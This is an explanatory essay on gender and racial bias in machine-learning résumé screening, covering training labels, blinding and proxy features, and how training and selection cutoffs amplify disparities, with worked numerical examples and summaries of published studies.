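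Li and colleagues trained a model only on interviewed applicants, to predict which of them would join the company. This avoids both labels that reflect the recruiters' prejudice, and the model worked well by the company's own standard. They estimate that 32% of the applicants it picked would have joined, compared with 10% of those the recruiters picked. But only 4.2% of the model's picks were Black or Hispanic, compared with 9.4% of the recruiters' picks, although the share of women was higher.

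One explanation for the drop is that interviews at the company led to jobs less often for Black and Hispanic applicants than for others, and the model learned this difference. These applicants made up less than 5% of hires, a smaller share than they had of interviews. Interviewers' prejudice or a difference in qualifications could have produced this gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' discretion may have biased the hiring outcomes and that they have no objective measure of quality to compare those outcomes with. Predicting hires instead of interviews replaced the recruiters' judgment with the interviewers', which may have been better or worse.

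This is weak evidence about which label Amazon used, since nobody outside the company knows whether it held women to a higher bar. If it did, and if it judged their performance accurately, models trained to predict the performance of engineers already on the staff should have raised the score of résumés containing the word "women's". The models lowered it, which fits better with a label that recorded who got an interview or a job, or with performance ratings that were themselves prejudiced.

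### An experiment with software engineers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment on a model that counted everyone without an offer as a failure. The applicants who gained were largely those recruiters tended to overlook, although the theory so far suggests that such a model should inherit prejudice.

A large company, which Cowgill doesn't name, trained the model on four years of applications for software-engineering jobs. The training data covered several hundred thousand résumés and over a million features, including degrees, former employers and the number of times each word appeared. An application counted as successful if the company had made an offer and unsuccessful otherwise, whether the applicant had failed an interview or never had one.

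The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants over roughly a year. It gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company chose half of these at random for an automatic interview and sent the other half to human screeners, who did not know about the model. Interviewers did not know which group an applicant came from, so they had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

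Screeners working alone interviewed about half of the applicants the model had approved. The automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected, and the remaining 20% had withdrawn. Cowgill calculated the pass rate for the extra 30% by comparing the two halves of the experiment and dividing the additional offers by the additional interviews. About 37% of these applicants passed.

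They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than applicants whom both the model and the screeners had chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer, although the figure in the body of the paper is about 15%. After being hired, they added and deleted more lines of code. That is a crude measure of productivity, but the company reviewed all new code for quality and did not reward employees for writing longer code.

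Cowgill writes that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without a referral, previous work experience or a job at a competitor. These applicants also accounted for the gains in productivity.

The experiment could only add interviews. Applicants whom the model scored below 10% still went to the human screeners, so nobody lost the chance of an interview because of the model. A company that let the model make all the decisions would also reject people whom recruiters now pick, and the results don't show how many of them would be good applicants.

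The paper is also unfinished. The March 2020 draft has the letter X in place of some comparison figures, and its sections on differences between applicants and on the role of inconsistent decisions have headings but no text. It is still a working paper, and Cowgill (2026), a CV, does not list it as published or under review.

### Why inconsistent decisions help

Cowgill attributes the result to inconsistency among the old screeners. They preferred conventional applicants, but their mood or some other irrelevant factor sometimes led them to interview an unconventional one. These chance interviews worked like small experiments from which the model could learn how unconventional applicants perform.

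A simple example shows how much inconsistency the model needs in screeners' choices. Suppose screeners repeatedly choose between two applicants for one interview. The applicant from a little-known college would pass the interview 50% of the time, and the applicant from a famous college would pass 25% of the time. The screeners usually, but not always, choose the applicant from the famous college.

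If screeners choose the applicant from the little-known college in 40% of cases, the records show offers for 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of that college's applicants and 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% of the famous college's. The model then learns to pick the little-known college's applicant every time, which leads to more offers than the screeners' choices did. If screeners choose that applicant in only 20% of cases, the recorded offer rates are 10% for the little-known college and 20% for the famous one. The model then picks the famous college's applicant every time, and applicants from the little-known college lose the occasional interviews they used to get. The model's preference switches when screeners choose the little-known college's applicant in one case in three. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), an earlier theory paper, adds that experts' decisions may make poor training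 data if the experts are too consistent.

St George's hoped that its program would remove inconsistencies between assessors. If the assessors were only slightly inconsistent, Cowgill's model implies that removing their inconsistencies would have made matters worse for the applicants they disfavored.

This result is consistent with Theorem 3, because Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on more and less prejudiced decisions, while Cowgill compares a model with the people it learned from. A model can inherit some of the recruiters' prejudice and still treat the disfavored group better than they did. It can also penalize a feature and still help the applicants who have it, as in the earlier calculation with the word "women's". In the experiment, Cowgill found that a feature's weight and the model's effect on applicants with that feature often had opposite signs.

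However, the mechanism depends on the disfavored applicants being better. Suppose both colleges' applicants would pass 50% of the time. The turning point then rises to one case in two, so any preference for the famous college leads the model to choose it every time. Most people who worry about sex or race have two equally able groups in mind, and with this label, inconsistent selection does not protect the disfavored group in that case. The same happens if interviewers fail half of the stronger applicants who deserve to pass, because the recorded pass rates are then equal. Cowgill shows that beyond a certain level of prejudice in the grading, no amount of inconsistency in the selection will help. Cowgill also concedes that recruiters may have been inconsistent enough about college majors or grades for a model to learn from, but too consistent about race or gender for it to do so.

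## Why removing sex from the résumé is not enough

After choosing a label, a company chooses the features. An obvious precaution, known as blinding the model or fairness through unawareness, is to leave out the applicant's sex, along with names, pronouns and anything else that states it. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) restates the usual objection that proxies remain. The surnames at St George's and the word "women's" in Amazon's models are examples.

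### How weak cues add up

Suppose there are ten cues, such as a sport, a verb or a college society, and each is 1.5 times as common on men's résumés as on women's. Suppose also that, among applicants of the same sex, having some of the cues makes the others no more or less likely. If half the applicants are men, the odds that an applicant is a man start at 1 to 1. The first cue raises them to 1.5 to 1, and the second to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. With all ten cues, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a 98% chance that the applicant is a man.

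Few résumés would have all ten cues. If each cue appears on 45% of men's résumés and 30% of women's, only about one man in 3,000 has the full set. But a missing cue is also evidence, since it makes it somewhat more likely that the applicant is a woman. The best guess of an applicant's sex is right 57.5% of the time with one cue, 69% with ten, and about 94% with a hundred, which is still far fewer than the roughly 50,000 terms Amazon's models used.

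Cues that overlap add less information. If all ten are words about the same sport and always appear together, they count as a single cue, and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. If they overlap only partly, each cue after the first might be 1.1 times as common among men as among women once the earlier ones are known. All ten then give odds of 1.5 × 1.1⁹, or about 3.5 to 1. Cues in real résumés overlap a lot, so multiplying their separate ratios usually overstates how much they reveal about an applicant's sex.

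A blinded model can penalize women without ever producing a guess about anyone's sex. Suppose recruiters interviewed 60% of men and 35% of women, and the cues have nothing to do with the job. The model that best matches those decisions gives each applicant a score of

0.60 − 0.25 × P(woman | résumé),

where the last term is the chance that a résumé with these cues belongs to a woman. Everyone pays a share of the 25-point penalty in proportion to that chance. A man with none of the ten cues loses 23 points, although the recruiters would not have penalized him at all. On average, women score 5 points below men if the model has ten cues and about 20 points below if it has a hundred. Blinding therefore narrows the gap in this example, but it achieves less as the number of cues grows.

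### How much real résumés reveal

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US information-technology firms. They paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, so that a model could not simply rely on differences between men's and women's careers. Then they deleted names, email addresses, hobbies and words such as "waitress", and trained a model to tell men's résumés from women's.

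Given one résumé from a man and one from a woman, the model correctly identified which was which 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler model that only weighted individual words was right 75% of the time. The strongest remaining signs included "eagle" and "scout" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college, for women.

The researchers then deleted more words, starting with the most revealing. After 10,000 deletions the figure was 72%, and after 40,000 it was 54%. A second model, which predicted callbacks, got no worse until the first model's figure had fallen to about 70%. So a company could remove a fair amount of information about sex, though not all of it, without making its callback predictions worse. Even this may be optimistic, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the first model after each round of deletions. A model trained on the shortened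 résumés might have found other cues to sex.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model, could identify an applicant's sex as they added details to anonymized résumés. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.47 when the résumé listed only spoken languages, 0.77 after activities were added, 0.86 after volunteering and 0.98 after hobbies. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

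Applicants who use a language model to write their résumés may add cues to their sex without knowing it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had several models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, changing only the name. They then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple word-weighting model still identified the sex of the original name 83% of the time for résumés by ChatGPT and 88% for those by Gemini. Much of the signal came from the word for a specialist. Résumés written for women tended to use the neutral *Fachkraft*, while ChatGPT more often used *Fachmann* for men. Replacing *Fachmann* with a neutral form didn't help, because the new form still differed from *Fachkraft*. The same method could barely tell German names from Turkish ones, so not every trait can be identified this way.

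These experiments show that a model could recover sex, but not that a rater penalizes women. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use medical images to make the point that a model may use only features that matter for its task, and those features may still reveal the group because they are more common in it. They also find that removing all information about the group can create new bias.

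### Biographies with and without "she"

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on blinding in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They collected 397,340 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and removed the first sentence of each, which stated the occupation. They then trained three types of model to predict the occupation from the remaining text. For each type, they trained one version on all of that text and another on the text without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

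For each occupation, the researchers compared the shares of women and men whom a model classified correctly. One model trained on the full text correctly classified 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model classified correctly.

Women and men each did worse in occupations where they were underrepresented. The correlation between the gender gap and the share of women in the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three types of model. Removing the explicit gender words reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74.

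Models could still guess a person's sex from the other words in the blinded biographies. They were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother". One model that predicted occupation put more weight on "women" when the pronouns were missing, which suggests it used the word as a substitute for them.

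The labels were the occupations in the biographies, so no recruiter's prejudice was involved. Most surgeons in the data are men, so a sign that someone is a woman makes "surgeon" a less likely answer. A model trained for accuracy will use that sign, and will fail to identify female surgeons more often than male ones. However, predicting a person's current occupation is easier and less contentious than predicting who deserves an interview, and the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would be in a résumé rater.

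### When a proxy is also a qualification

Softball is irrelevant to most jobs, so removing it from a résumé loses little useful information. A career break is harder to classify. More women than men take one, so it helps reveal an applicant's sex, but someone who has been out of work for three years may also have out-of-date skills.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each of two companies, and 100 of the men and 400 of the women have had a career break. Recruiters at company A don't care about breaks but prefer men. They interview 60% of men and 35% of women. Recruiters at company B ignore sex but dislike breaks, and interview 40% of people with a break and 50% of everyone else.

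Without the column for sex, the two companies' records are identical. Company A's recruiters interviewed 200 of the 500 applicants with a break (60 men and 140 women), or 40%, and 750 of the 1,500 without one (540 men and 210 women), or 50%. A blinded model therefore learns the same 10-point penalty for a break at both companies, although at company A the penalty comes entirely from prejudice against women.

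The column for sex makes it possible to tell the two companies apart. At company A, a break makes no difference among men or among women, while at company B it makes the same difference for both. Even then, the records only show what the recruiters responded to, not whether people who return from a break do the job less well.

A job-related club raises the same problem. Tan and colleagues used membership of a robotics club as one of their male cues, but concede that a recruiter could reasonably take it as a sign of technical interest. Most features probably carry some information about both sex and suitability for the job. Barocas (2019) writes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to determine how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected group to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use.

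### Dividing a gap into its parts

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to measure the two roles separately. They used US population statistics to build 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, so that sex, race, education, experience, names and places of residence were correlated roughly as they are in reality. Language models, some of which read the résumés as images, scored each one from 0 to 100.

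The researchers counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and state of residence as proxies. They estimated how the average score would change if, for example, women had the qualifications they would have had as men but kept their other characteristics. They did the same for the proxies and averaged the results over the two possible orders of making these changes. This splits the indirect part of the score gap into a share due to qualifications and a share due to proxies. The rest of the gap is the direct effect.

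Qualifications and proxies both contributed to the gap in 53 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait. Only qualifications contributed in six combinations, and only proxies in another six. In six more, the direct and indirect effects canceled out, so a simple comparison of average scores would have shown no gap.

A direct effect appeared in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not state sex or race and had no photograph. Since a model can respond only to what is on the page, the effect must have come from something there that the estimates did not fully capture. First names are a plausible source, because the analysis grouped features with many different values into broader categories.

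The method is useful, but its result depends on what counts as a qualification, and no calculation can decide that. Years of experience count as one here, so if women have fewer years because of career breaks, the resulting gap in scores is treated as legitimate. An employer who thinks that long experience adds little in a particular job could stop counting it as a qualification and get a different answer from the same scores. Yu and colleagues say that their division is one of several possible ones. They have not yet tested whether the method correctly measures a prejudice of known size.

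### When blinding helps

Blinding can still be worth doing. It narrowed the gaps in *Bias in Bios* with almost no loss of accuracy, and at company A it would reduce the gap between men and women from 25 points to 3, because a career break is the only available proxy for sex.

Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, used a simulation to test when hiding the traits that attract bias helps. Models trained on biased records had to pick the best of five candidates. The candidates had measures of ability, traits that attracted bias, and otherwise irrelevant features correlated with those traits. When the correlation was 0.2 and the bias was strongest, hiding the traits improved the models' predictions by around 25% on average. When the correlation was 0.8, hiding them made hardly any difference. The models relied instead on the correlated features,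 which they had made little use of when the traits were available.

Even features with a correlation of only 0.2 with sex can reveal it if there are many of them. In the earlier calculation, a hundred cues, each with a correlation of only about 0.15, were enough to identify sex 94% of the time. The risk therefore depends on how well all the features together predict sex, which a company can check by training a model to do so, as Parasurama and Sedoc did.

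Weak proxies may also explain a result from lending. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a blinded model did better than models with explicit fairness adjustments. However, the data were artificial, and real loan applications may contain stronger proxies.

Blinding also has to cover more than the name. Keita and colleagues gave five language models matched male and female résumés that differed in name, title and pronouns, and in wording such as "technical lead" or "people manager". The models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

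### When a model should have the information

The opposing argument is that a model can treat women more fairly if sex is one of its features. The two companies show how this could work. The table gives the average scores for men and women under three approaches, next to the recruiters' interview rates.

| | Company A: men | Company A: women | Company B: men | Company B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
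| Recruiters' decisions | 60% | 35% | 49% | 46% |
| Model that uses sex | 60% | 35% | 49% | 46% |
| Blinded model | 49% | 46% | 49% | 46% |
| Model trained with sex, which then treats everyone as the same sex mix | 47.5% | 47.5% | 49% | 46% |

Adding sex as an input and changing nothing else is the worst choice at company A, because the model then copies the whole prejudice. The last approach uses applicants' sex only during training. The model learns that the penalty is for sex, not for career breaks, and the company then scores every applicant as if they were half male and half female. This removes the prejudice at company A and keeps the penalty for breaks at company B. It works here because the recruiters' prejudice is a fixed deduction for being a woman. If they had marked down career breaks because mothers take them, the model would learn a penalty for the breaks and keep applying it.

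Using sex in the score itself can help when the label is accurate and a feature predicts different outcomes for men and women. Suppose 50% of people without a career break would do well in a job. Among people with a break, 50% of women would do well but only 30% of men, perhaps because more of the men's breaks followed a dismissal. If women account for 80% of the breaks, a model that isn't given the applicant's sex gives everyone with a break a 46% chance of doing well. That is 4 percentage points too low for the women and 16 too high for the men, and a model that used sex could get both right. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) argues more generally that leaving out sensitive attributes can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

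A company that wants similar selection rates for men and women must also decide whether its hiring rule should take sex into account. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes a simulated employer that had always hired on work experience alone. Men had 11 years on average and women 5, so the employer hired far more men. The researchers then applied a method that uses sex during training to bring the two hiring rates closer together, but produces a rule that does not use it. The only other feature was hair length, which was irrelevant to the job. Because women tended to have longer hair, the rule began to reward long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and selected some long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired before. An open adjustment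 for sex would have directed the help to women, regardless of their hair length.

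## How training and cutoffs enlarge a disparity

In the example with 400 applicants, a cutoff turned a gap of 20 percentage points into a gap of 50. A gap can grow in several ways, some during training and others when a company turns scores into decisions. All of them can happen with a single round of training, before the company retrains the model on its own selections.

### A formula for amplification

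Let m and w be the shares of men and women who have a positive label in the data, such as an interview. Let m̂ and ŵ be the shares for whom the model predicts one. Then

amplification = (m̂ − ŵ) − (m − w).

A positive result means the model enlarged a gap in men's favor, and zero means it reproduced the gap. A negative result means the gap shrank or, if the decrease was larger than the recruiters' gap, reversed. For the two softball groups, the recruiters' interview rates were 45% and 25%, and the model's pass rates were 50% and 0%. The formula therefore gives (50 − 0) − (45 − 25), or 30 percentage points.

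Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed a more general version that can handle several groups and outcomes. For each group a and outcome t, it starts with the change

Δ = P(model predicts t | a) − P(t | a).

Δ keeps its sign if the outcome was more common in that group than overall, and changes sign if it was less common. The measure is the average of these values over all pairs of group and outcome. In the softball example, the model passes 5 points more of one group than the recruiters did and 25 points fewer of the other. Both changes widen the existing gap, so the measure is the average of 5 and 25, or 15 points. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the measure is always half the simple formula's result.

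"Directional" refers to which prediction influences the other. A program that labels photographs may predict both what a person is doing and whether the person is a man or a woman. The person's sex can influence the program's guess about the activity, or the activity can influence its guess about the sex. Wang and Russakovsky measure the two influences separately, and *DPA* (2024), a later measure, keeps the distinction. A résumé rater normally predicts only the outcome, so only the influence of sex on the outcome matters here.

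*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older measure and, according to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), the term "bias amplification". The measure is based on men's share of the people with a given outcome, which can mislead when one group is much larger. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and recruiters interview 30% of the men and 40% of the women. Men are 75% of the interviewees, so interviews count as skewed toward men. If a model then picks 20% of the men and 60% of the women, the men's share falls to 57%. By the older measure, bias has decreased, although the gap in selection rates in women's favor has grown from 10 percentage points to 40.

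### Choosing the likelier answer

Suppose recruiters approved 60% of men and 40% of women whose résumés were otherwise identical. A model that estimates each person's chance of approval will give the men 0.60 and the women 0.40, which reproduces the gap. But if the model has to answer yes or no, and its builder wants as many correct answers as possible, it should give the more likely answer each time. It then approves every man and no woman, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

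This is the most accurate choice available, and it matches the recruiters' decisions 60% of the time for both sexes. A model that approved a random 60% of the men and a random 40% of the women would keep the gap at 20 points, but it would match the recruiters' decisions only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Real résumés also differ in ways other than sex, which limits the effect. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for how much the most accurate model over-predicts the more common label when the evidence for each label follows a bell curve. The paper does not apply the formula to men and women, but one can apply it to each sex separately. In the table below, recruiters approve 60% of men and 40% of women, and the model can tell the sexes apart, directly or through proxies. Only the quality of the other evidence changes.

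| Model agrees with recruiters | Men approved | Women approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 63% | 79.8% | 20.2% | 60 |
| 71% | 67.5% | 32.5% | 35 |
| 85% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 23 |
| 93% | 60.4% | 39.6% | 21 |

Amplification is therefore worst when the rest of the résumé predicts the recruiters' decisions poorly. This is a concern with Amazon's tool, whose recommendations were almost random, although it gave stars rather than yes-or-no answers.

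Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable because any correction makes the model less accurate. But a résumé rater's accuracy may measure only how often its ratings match the earlier recruiters' decisions. An employer who suspects those recruiters of prejudice loses little if the ratings match their decisions less often.

The best-known measurement of amplification used photographs, as did many later experiments. Zhao and colleagues worked with about 60,000 images of 212 activities and trained a model to name the activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training data but in only 16% of the model's predictions, so the gap between women and men doubled from 34 points to 68. The model also labeled everyone tuning something, such as an instrument, as a man, although 12% of the people doing this in the training data were women.

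Cooking was an extreme case. Across all activities, the favored sex's share rose by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points where it already exceeded 70%. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. As described above, amplification probably occurs because the model can improve its odds of being right about an unclear picture by choosing the most common combination of person and activity.

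### Strict cutoffs

Many employers rank applicants and take the top few. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the average man scores 0.3 standard deviations higher. The table shows what happens as the employer raises the cutoff. Its last column is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. US guidance treats a value below 0.8 as a warning.

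| Women who pass | Men who pass | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 61.8% | 11.8 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 29.4% | 9.4 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 8.9% | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 2.1% | 1.1 | 0.47 |

The scores are the same in every row. Near the middle of a bell curve, many people of both sexes fall on either side of the cutoff. Far out in the tail, the curve falls steeply, so a small shift changes the number of people beyond the cutoff by a large proportion.

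As the cutoff tightens from the 50% row to the 5% row, the gap in points shrinks by two-thirds, so the subtraction formula shows less disparity, but the ratio gets much worse. The ratio is more informative when few people pass, because it describes who ends up on the shortlist. Here, a gap of only 4 points means that a man's chance of passing is nearly twice a woman's.

Amazon reportedly wanted its tool to pick five résumés from 100. If the pool had 50 men and 50 women, with the same 0.3 gap in scores, the top five would include about 3.3 men and 1.7 women on average. If recruiters read the top 50 résumés instead, they would see about 28 men and 22 women. In a pool of 80 men and 20 women, the top five would include an average of 0.6 women, compared with 1 if there were no gap.

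A strict cutoff amplifies the prejudice in the training data only if it is stricter than the recruiters were. Suppose the recruiters used to interview about half of all applicants, and the company now lets a model choose one in twenty. The ratio of the disfavored group's selection rate to the favored group's falls from about 0.8 to below 0.6, even if the model has copied the recruiters' opinions perfectly. If the recruiters had always chosen one in twenty, their own ratio would have been just as low.

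A model can also amplify a gap without a stricter cutoff. Suppose recruiters' opinions of men and women differ by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, and the model captures only a quarter of the variation in those opinions within each sex. Its scores are then half as spread out. If proxies let it capture the full average difference between men and women, that difference becomes 0.6 standard deviations of the model's scores. A cutoff that passes 5% of women then passes 14.8% of men, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.34, compared with 0.56 if the same share of women were selected using the recruiters' opinions. As in the forced choice, the disparity grows because the model loses much of the variation within each sex but keeps the average difference between them.

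Cutoffs can also undo the benefit of blinding. In the earlier example with ten cues to an applicant's sex, recruiters had interviewed 60% of men and 35% of women, a gap of 25 points. The blinded model's average scores for men and women differed by only 5 points. But an applicant needs at least five of the "male" cues to score above 0.50, and about 50% of men and 15% of women have that many. A cutoff of 0.50 therefore produces a gap of about 35 points, wider than the recruiters' gap.

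A cutoff can pass a smaller share of women than men even when their average scores are equal. For example, if women's scores are 10% less spread out than men's, a cutoff that passes 5% of men passes 3.4% of women. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a paper on the résumé summaries that language models write, warns that averages can miss effects at the extremes.

### Weak cues and scarce data

Forced choices and strict cutoffs would enlarge a gap even if training found the best possible weights. Training on limited data usually doesn't find them, and the resulting errors may not cancel out.

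Leino and colleagues studied how weak cues, features that are each only slightly informative, can enlarge a disparity. They generated artificial data in which two labels were equally common. Each label had one strong cue, but hundreds of weak cues all pointed to the same label. An ideal model would predict each label half the time. Models trained by repeated small adjustments gave the weak cues too much weight, so they too often predicted the label those cues favored, about 74% of the time in one test with 1,000 weak cues. The problem lessened with more training examples.

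A word such as "executed" on a résumé is a weak cue. Suppose its correct weight is +0.07, and that twenty similar verbs each deserve the same. Together they should multiply the odds of a yes by about 4, but if training doubles each weight, they multiply the odds by about 16. Men use these verbs more often, so they would get most of the extra benefit. Amazon's models may have been prone to this because they weighed so many terms. But Leino and colleagues measured how often a model over-predicts a label, not how it treats two groups, so applying their result to men and women is an extrapolation.

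This kind of amplification makes a model less accurate, so removing it need not reduce accuracy. On one medical dataset, keeping only the most influential features reduced the over-prediction from 47 percentage points to 10 and raised accuracy from roughly chance to 90%. On two other datasets, there was little over-prediction to begin with, and dropping the less influential features made hardly any difference. Some other training methods also produced less over-prediction from the same artificial data.

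### Learning the easiest signal first

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created a bias in image data to test when amplification occurs. They took standard collections of small images, gave each image one of two labels according to what it showed, and inverted some of the images to create two artificial groups. They controlled how strongly group membership predicted the label by inverting a larger share of the images with one label than with the other.

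The models consistently amplified the bias when group membership partly determined the label, and usually amplified it more as the bias got stronger. They did not amplify it when group and label were unrelated, because there was no bias to amplify, or when the group completely determined the label, because the bias could not get any larger.

Amplification was greatest early in training. The models quickly learned the easy task of telling inverted images from ordinary ones and used this as a shortcut to the label. As they learned to recognize the objects, amplification declined, though it rose slightly again near the end. The researchers then swapped the tasks, so that the models had to predict whether an image was inverted and the object determined the group. This time the models reduced the bias early in training. In another test, each image blended a picture that determined the group with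 one that determined the label. The models reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was the clearer of the two.

Résumé rating probably resembles the case in which the group is easier to recognize than the label. Parasurama and Sedoc's model could usually tell a man's résumé from a woman's even without the names, and predicting who will do well in a job is much harder. But inverted images are a very artificial stand-in for men and women, and Hall and colleagues warn that their results cover only images with two labels and two groups.

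Their results on the amount of data only partly match those of Leino and colleagues. Beyond a certain point, more training images reduced amplification. But very small training sets also produced less of it, apparently because the models hadn't learned the bias well enough to exaggerate it. Amplification was greatest in the smallest and largest models. The setting that gave the best accuracy was close to, but not the same as, the one that gave the least amplification.

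### When one group is small

A small group has another disadvantage. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, divide the total error that training tries to reduce into two parts:

L = L₁ + L₀,

where L₁ comes from the majority and L₀ from the minority. If the minority makes up 3% of the examples, L₀ is usually a small part of the total. Almost any change that reduces the total error quickly is a change that helps with the majority. Training therefore tends to head for what the paper calls a stereotypical predictor, the model one would get by leaving the minority out.

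The paper proves that, when L₀ is small enough and some technical conditions hold, every such predictor has a close neighbor that takes everyone into account. This makes the last part of training slow, because the total error is almost flat near the stereotypical predictor and each adjustment is proportional to the slope.

The paper illustrates this with a model that has a single weight, x. The majority's error is x²/2, which is lowest at zero. The minority's error is δ(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at c, where δ is a small number that represents the imbalance. With δ = 0.01, the total error is lowest at about 0.0099c. If training starts at −2c and moves by 0.01 times the slope at each step, it takes about 525 steps to reach zero, the majority's best value, and roughly 450 more to cover 99% of the remaining distance to 0.0099c. The final weight is still much closer to the majority's best value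 than to the minority's, so longer training does not help much if the two groups need different weights and the model has only one.

In an experiment with images, the minority made up about 3% of the training data. The researchers trained a network on the majority alone, then continued with all the data. The network needed another 469 epochs (passes through the training data) on average to get from the stereotypical predictor to its neighbor, although the distance between the two was only 0.6% of the overall size of the network's weights.

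That figure comes from a network deliberately given an unfavorable start. A network of the same type that started from random weights took about 100 epochs to reach 99% accuracy overall and about 140 to reach it for the minority, compared with about 600 for the minority after the unfavorable start.

The paper's test on census records is closer to hiring. The task was to predict whether a person had a high income, and the minority was high-income women, who made up 3% of the training data. A model that has learned that women earn less would get these women wrong. The model in the test took about five times as long to reach 90% accuracy for them as for everyone together. A developer who watched only overall accuracy could easily have stopped training too soon, since a model can be wrong about all of these women and still be right 97% of the time. However, the researchers mostly measured accuracy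 on the training data, and the model may be less accurate for high-income women it wasn't trained on.

### Amplification with groups of equal size

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can amplify a disparity even if both groups are the same size. The paper defines amplification by prediction errors rather than selection rates. It takes the difference between the groups' errors when they share one model, and divides it by the difference when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. For example, if separate models have errors of 10 for men and 12 for women, and a shared model has errors of 9 and 15, the difference grows from 2 to 6 and the ratio is 3.

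A model shared by two groups can enlarge a disparity when the same feature means different things in each group, as with the career breaks in the earlier example. The model has to compromise, and the compromise can be worse for one group than for the other. In the theory, which covers linear models with normally distributed features, large models are especially prone to this amplification when they have about as many features as training examples. The amplification persists when there are more features than examples. A résumé rater with 50,000 terms and a few thousand training résumés would be in that range, though word counts are far from normally distributed.

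Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training. But Subramonian and colleagues find that when a model has more parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) than training examples, longer training generally increases amplification up to a plateau. With fewer parameters than examples, it generally reduces the disparity. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Bachoc and colleagues measure how long the minority takes to catch up on data the model has seen, while Subramonian and colleagues measure errors on new data. A company can't take a training time from either paper, so it would have to track each group's results on held-out applicants as training proceeds.

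### Amplification that comes from the comparison

Some reported amplification is due more to how it was measured than to the model. Wang and Russakovsky reexamined the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for a second collection of photographs, used for naming objects. The model had labeled 75.6% of the people as men, but only 71.2% were men. After Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff for labeling someone a man so that the two shares matched, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

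They also found that some of the amplification came from inferring gender from objects, which doesn't concern a résumé rater. Men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model detected a keyboard and predicted that the person was a man. In pictures of men, it detected keyboards less often than it should have. These checks don't cover the cooking figures, which came from the other collection, but they weaken the case that training by itself had made the stereotypes much worse.

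Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found a similar problem with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared the share of women in them with the share in the training images for the same occupation. On average, the imbalance between the sexes was 12.57 percentage points greater in the generated pictures.

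The requests, however, did not resemble the captions in the training data. People who write captions tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. Among images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated it, compared with 30% of those for men. The request "a photo of the face of a mechanic" is therefore most like the captions that don't mention sex, whose images show fewer women. When the researchers compared the generated pictures only with images whose captions were worded similarly and didn't mention sex, amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as requests, it was 0.68 points. Most of the apparent amplification was therefore an artifact of this mismatch, but chance does not easily explain the small part that remained.

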